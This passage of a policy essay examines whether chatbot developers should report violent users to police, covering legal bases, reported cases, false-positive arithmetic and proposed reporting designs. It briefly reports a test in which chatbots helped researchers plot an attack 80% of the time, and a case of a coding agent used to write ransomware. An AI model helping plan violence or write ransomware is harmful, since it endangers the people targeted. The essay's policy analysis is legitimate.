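In the last case, a customer uses a coding agent to write ransomware, draft a ransom note and list possible victims. The developer is in much the same position as a cloud host whose customer spreads ransomware. If a hospital is on the list, the developer is allowed to tell American police, and Article 18 might require it to tell European police. If the targets are accounting firms, Article 18 does not apply, and an American developer would need a less certain legal basis for reporting, such as the user's consent. Sanctions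 law might also require a report to the US Treasury.

American and European law give the developer the least help in the ransomware case, yet it may be the easiest of the three to judge because the developer's evidence is best there. The agent's log records what the customer had it do, so it is more like a bank's transaction record than a user's expression of anger. Security testers do similar work with their clients' permission, but the developer can ask to see a contract.

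### What is different about a chatbot

Violent language is common in chatbot conversations and mostly harmless, because people ask for help with crime novels, act out scenes from video games and complain about their lives. Diab doubts that companies can pick out the dangerous cases from fragments of text. A company can sometimes find more context. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), an Oklahoma man angry about a refund wrote in a support chat that he would come to Anthropic's office with his pistol. A security employee ran a background check, found a history of violence and told the police that he considered the threat credible. The background check made the report more useful, but few customers would expect a software company to look up their criminal records.

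A conversation that a developer reports also contains its own model's replies. In March 2026, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate published a test in which researchers asked ten chatbots to help plot an attack. The chatbots helped 80% of the time on average, according to The New Republic's *AI Chatbots Are Unleashing Violence Among Kids*. A company that reports a user may therefore be handing over evidence against its own product, which gives it a reason not to report or to leave out the model's replies.

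A reporting law should require providers to include both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies from the relevant exchange, rather than leave the contents of the report to the provider, as § 2258A largely does. In a Brazilian case, OpenAI told the FBI about a 36-year-old farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers, and the FBI alerted Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held him for 54 days before releasing him with an electronic tag, Rijo reports. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI handed over only his queries, not ChatGPT's answers. If so, investigators could not easily tell whether he had raised a subject himself or was responding to the chatbot.

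When a developer sells access to another business, its filter may detect a threat from a user whom only the business can identify. Lange argues that a developer's duties to users should depend on what it controls, so a company that controls monitoring and decides when to intervene owes the duties that go with those powers. The same principle would suit reporting. The developer could alert the business, which would identify the user and call the police. If the business did not respond, the developer would call the police itself.

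Some services keep no record of prompts after the model answers. A filter can still refuse a dangerous request, but no one can review the conversation afterwards. Legislators could require these services to keep flagged conversations, though a law firm or hospital may have chosen the service because it keeps nothing. Users can also download some models and run them on their own machines, where no provider sees the prompts. Lange excludes these models from his account, and a duty on providers would not cover this use. Reporting therefore works best against people who are careless or impulsive, or who half hope that someone will notice.

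### How many reports would be right?

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, of whom 100 are planning an attack in a given year. An automated filter flags 90% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. That makes 90 true flags and about a million false ones.

Reviewers then read the flagged conversations. They keep 90% of the true flags and clear 99.9% of the false ones, so the company reports 81 planners and about 1,000 other people. Only about 7.5% of the people it reports are planners, and it still misses 19 planners.

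The calculation is simpler with odds. At the start, the odds that any given user is a planner are about 1 to 10 million. Each stage multiplies the odds by the share of planners it keeps, divided by the share of other people it keeps. For both the filter and the reviewers, that is 0.9 / 0.001 = 900:

(1 / 10,000,000) × 900 × 900 = 0.081

Odds of 0.081 to 1 equal a probability of 0.081 / 1.081, or about 7.5%. All these figures are invented, and changing one at a time shows which affect the result most.

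| Assumption changed | True reports | False reports | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| The filter catches 99% of planners | 89 | 1,000 | 8% |
| The filter wrongly flags 0.01% of other users | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Reviewers clear only 99% of false flags | 81 | 10,000 | 0.8% |
| 1,000 users are planning an attack | 810 | 1,000 | 45% |
| 10 users are planning an attack | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |

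A filter that catches more people planning attacks saves lives but hardly changes the share of reports that are correct. That share depends mostly on how many people are planning attacks, which nobody knows, and on how often the company suspects the wrong person.

The assumption about reviewers is probably generous. Reviewers see only conversations that the software has flagged as dangerous, so the innocent ones they see are the hardest to recognise. Even for suicide, which is far more common than mass murder, detection has technical limits when users do not state their intentions openly, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots*.

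The filter's error rate is also harder to achieve than it looks, because it applies to each user over a whole year. If the filter instead wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless conversations, independently each time, someone who had 100 such conversations would have almost a 10% chance of being flagged. With a billion such users, the filter would wrongly flag about 95 million people.

Reviewing even a million flags at five minutes each would take about 83,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for nearly 50 people. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review.

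A report about someone who is not planning an attack can still be useful, because he may be suicidal or hitting his partner. But a 7.5% success rate might be high enough to justify a careful conversation with a crisis worker and far too low to justify sending armed officers to his home.

### Do warnings and reports prevent attacks?

Attackers often reveal their intent in advance. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) covers 170 people who carried out such shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019. Of these, 79 (46.5%) had told someone beforehand that they intended harm, including 12 of the 13 who attacked schools below college level.

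Most of the 79 people who gave a warning did so in person, often to a partner, colleague or friend. Ten gave their warning online, and only two told the police. In 44 cases the warning was about violence in general and didn't mention a shooting. A company that waits for a target, a weapon and a date before reporting would miss many such warnings, so OpenAI had good reason to loosen its test.

However, the study covers only people who went on to kill, so it cannot show how many others say the same things and never hurt anyone. The error calculation depends on that number. Some attackers also give no usable warning. Robert Bowers, who attacked a Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018, posted often on the social network Gab, but *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* identifies only one post as an explicit warning, which he published about a minute before he went in.

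People who hear a threat often do nothing about it. *Teacher and Peer Responses to Warning Behavior in 11 School Shooting Cases* describes research in which fellow students mostly took threats as jokes or doubted that the person could carry them out. An FBI study of active shooters found that someone had reported worrying behaviour to law enforcement in 41% of cases, according to School Transportation News' *FBI active shooter report reveals a troubling different image*. This figure shows that telling the police is often not enough, but it cannot show how many attacks such reports prevent, because the attack went ahead in every case studied.

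When a provider reports a user, the police may have no crime to investigate. The FBI acknowledges in a leaflet on pre-attack behaviour that authorities may struggle to decide how to intervene before anyone has broken the law. In Tumbler Ridge, the police already knew Jesse Van Rootselaar. Diab writes that officers had made several mental-health calls to her home and had seized guns there, which the lawful owner then petitioned to get back. A referral from OpenAI would not have been the first warning, but it might have changed how the police saw the earlier ones.

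School tip lines offer more encouraging evidence. *Bullying, Suicide, Substance Use, and Mass Harm* (Thulin, Goodrum and colleagues, 2026) describes one in North Carolina that received 18,024 tips between November 2019 and May 2023. Trained crisis counsellors read each tip and can question the sender through an encrypted chat. They send life-threatening cases to emergency services and the rest to the school, which records how it responded.

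About 10% of the tips mentioned a firearm, and 38% of those, or roughly 680 tips, concerned a possible school shooting, according to WCMU (2024). Sandy Hook Promise, the charity that helps run the line, says it averted six planned school attacks (University of Michigan School of Public Health, *Anonymous tip line flags thousands of firearm threats in schools*). The charity also counts 109 imminent suicides averted.

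Six attacks from about 680 tips is roughly one attack per 110 tips. This ratio is not an error rate, because several tips may concern one student and some plots may have surfaced through tips that mentioned no gun. The charity also has an interest in the line's success, and *Securing schools, protecting minds*, a review of measures against weapons in schools, cautions that the results rest on retrospective administrative data. Still, the people who sent these tips often knew the student, and a chatbot company that has only a transcript should not expect to do much better.

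Reporting might also deter people from talking. Peterson and colleagues found that shooters who had been suicidal or had received counselling were more likely to have revealed their plans, and they interpret many of the warnings as cries for help. They warn that a bad response will discourage people from speaking up. Diab predicts that users who fear a police report will change what they tell a chatbot or stop confiding in it. This is plausible, but he offers no measurements. Companies could test it by checking whether users mention violent or suicidal thoughts less often after a widely publicised referral.

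A thousand mistaken reports a year would hardly burden police forces around the world, but a million would overwhelm them. Diab notes that officers already struggle with the volume of digital evidence, and each report would require them to gather the context that the company lacked. People reported by mistake can also suffer, since, as Van Dort points out, a police visit can startle someone and escalate into serious harm.

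### Choosing a design

The least intrusive option is to permit reporting without requiring it. Congress could clarify that the emergency exception covers chatbots, extend it to reports made to foreign police, and create a safe harbour that protects companies from lawsuits when they report in good faith. This would create little pressure to report doubtful cases, but a company that preferred to stay silent still could.

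Companies may also use a permission to report most readily when they are threatened themselves. Anthropic filed at least nine police reports in 2026 about threats to its staff and offices, and five of them concerned messages in Claude conversations or support chats, according to The San Francisco Focal. It gave the police identifying information in all five, even when its security staff doubted the threat. In July a user wrote that he would bring explosives to the company's headquarters that afternoon. Anthropic reported him the next day, although the analyst who spoke to the police did not find the threat credible. Reporting a bomb threat is reasonable, but companies should be at least as ready to report a threat to a school.

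A binding duty to report threats to life would set a minimum standard for every company. Van Dort favours one but admits that it might not resolve cases as unclear as Tumbler Ridge. She expects large companies to adapt easily because they already operate under Article 18, but the German figures make that doubtful. The greater danger is that companies fined for failing to report, but not for reporting mistakenly, would report whenever in doubt, as banks do. In the invented example, if caution led reviewers to clear 99% of false flags instead of 99.9%, they would report ten times as many innocent people to the police.

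A narrow duty could avoid many of these problems. It could apply only once a human reviewer has concluded that a threat to life is credible, with fines for companies that have no working process rather than for a single misjudgement. Because it would not compel anyone to search, it would also be less likely to turn companies into agents of the state. Companies could evade this duty by employing no reviewers, so the law would also need to require them to review serious flags. Legislators would have to word that requirement carefully to keep it from becoming a general duty to monitor.

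The NYU Center on Tech Policy's *Between 988 and 911* proposes something similar. Chatbot companies would have to adopt, disclose and follow a policy on violent users, and regulators would judge whether they did so in good faith. Human reviewers would refer credible, specific and imminent threats. Companies would keep discretion over content that was worrying but not clearly illegal, and the 988 crisis line could help some users. This would limit false reports, but the student with no date in mind might again fall outside the mandatory part.

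Publishing companies' criteria for reporting to police, and the number of reports they make, would show whether their discretion works. California's AB 1988, as amended in April, would have required operators to publish a policy on how they identify and respond to threats, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026). It would also have required a moderator to record the reasons for each decision. These records would let an auditor examine decisions not to call the police, which otherwise come to light only after an attack.

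Every company would also have to publish figures that OpenAI's total of referrals leaves out, such as outcomes and missed attacks. OpenAI's promised safety report may not include these figures because, as Rijo notes, the company will decide which findings are meaningful enough to share. Companies could give the full criteria to a regulator and a simpler version to the public, to keep careful plotters from exploiting them.

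An expert clearing house between companies and the police could improve the accuracy of reports. If it received the 1,081 reports from the example, passed on 90% of the true ones and filtered out 90% of the false ones, the police would receive about 73 true reports and 100 false ones, so 42% would be true instead of 7.5%. However, the police would miss eight more planners and receive reports somewhat later, so companies should still call them directly when an attack seems close.

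These experts would need information that the company's reviewers did not have. Otherwise they would only repeat the same guess. Diab objects that they would still be working from fragments of private conversations scanned by software. North Carolina's counsellors can question the person who sent a tip, but a chatbot company's report comes with no such witness. A clearing house could, however, compare several companies' reports about the same person, employ biologists for the pathogen case, or have a crisis worker contact the user.

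A private organisation might be able to do some of this. ThroughLine, a start-up that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired to direct users to crisis support, is exploring whether to extend its work to violent extremism, according to The Express Tribune (2026). Users might talk more openly to a crisis worker than to a police officer. But if Congress gave a clearing house special legal powers, courts might treat it as part of the government, as the Tenth Circuit did with NCMEC, and limit what it could read without a warrant.

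Legislators should probably start by requiring companies to publish their figures, because they can't sensibly set a reporting trigger while the error rates are guesses. They could fix the gaps in the emergency exception at the same time. A clearing house makes more sense once companies are sending enough uncertain reports to justify its cost. Under a narrow binding duty, companies would then have somewhere to send cases that are serious but not urgent. Ransomware aimed at accounting firms would still need separate rules, because it doesn't threaten anyone's life.
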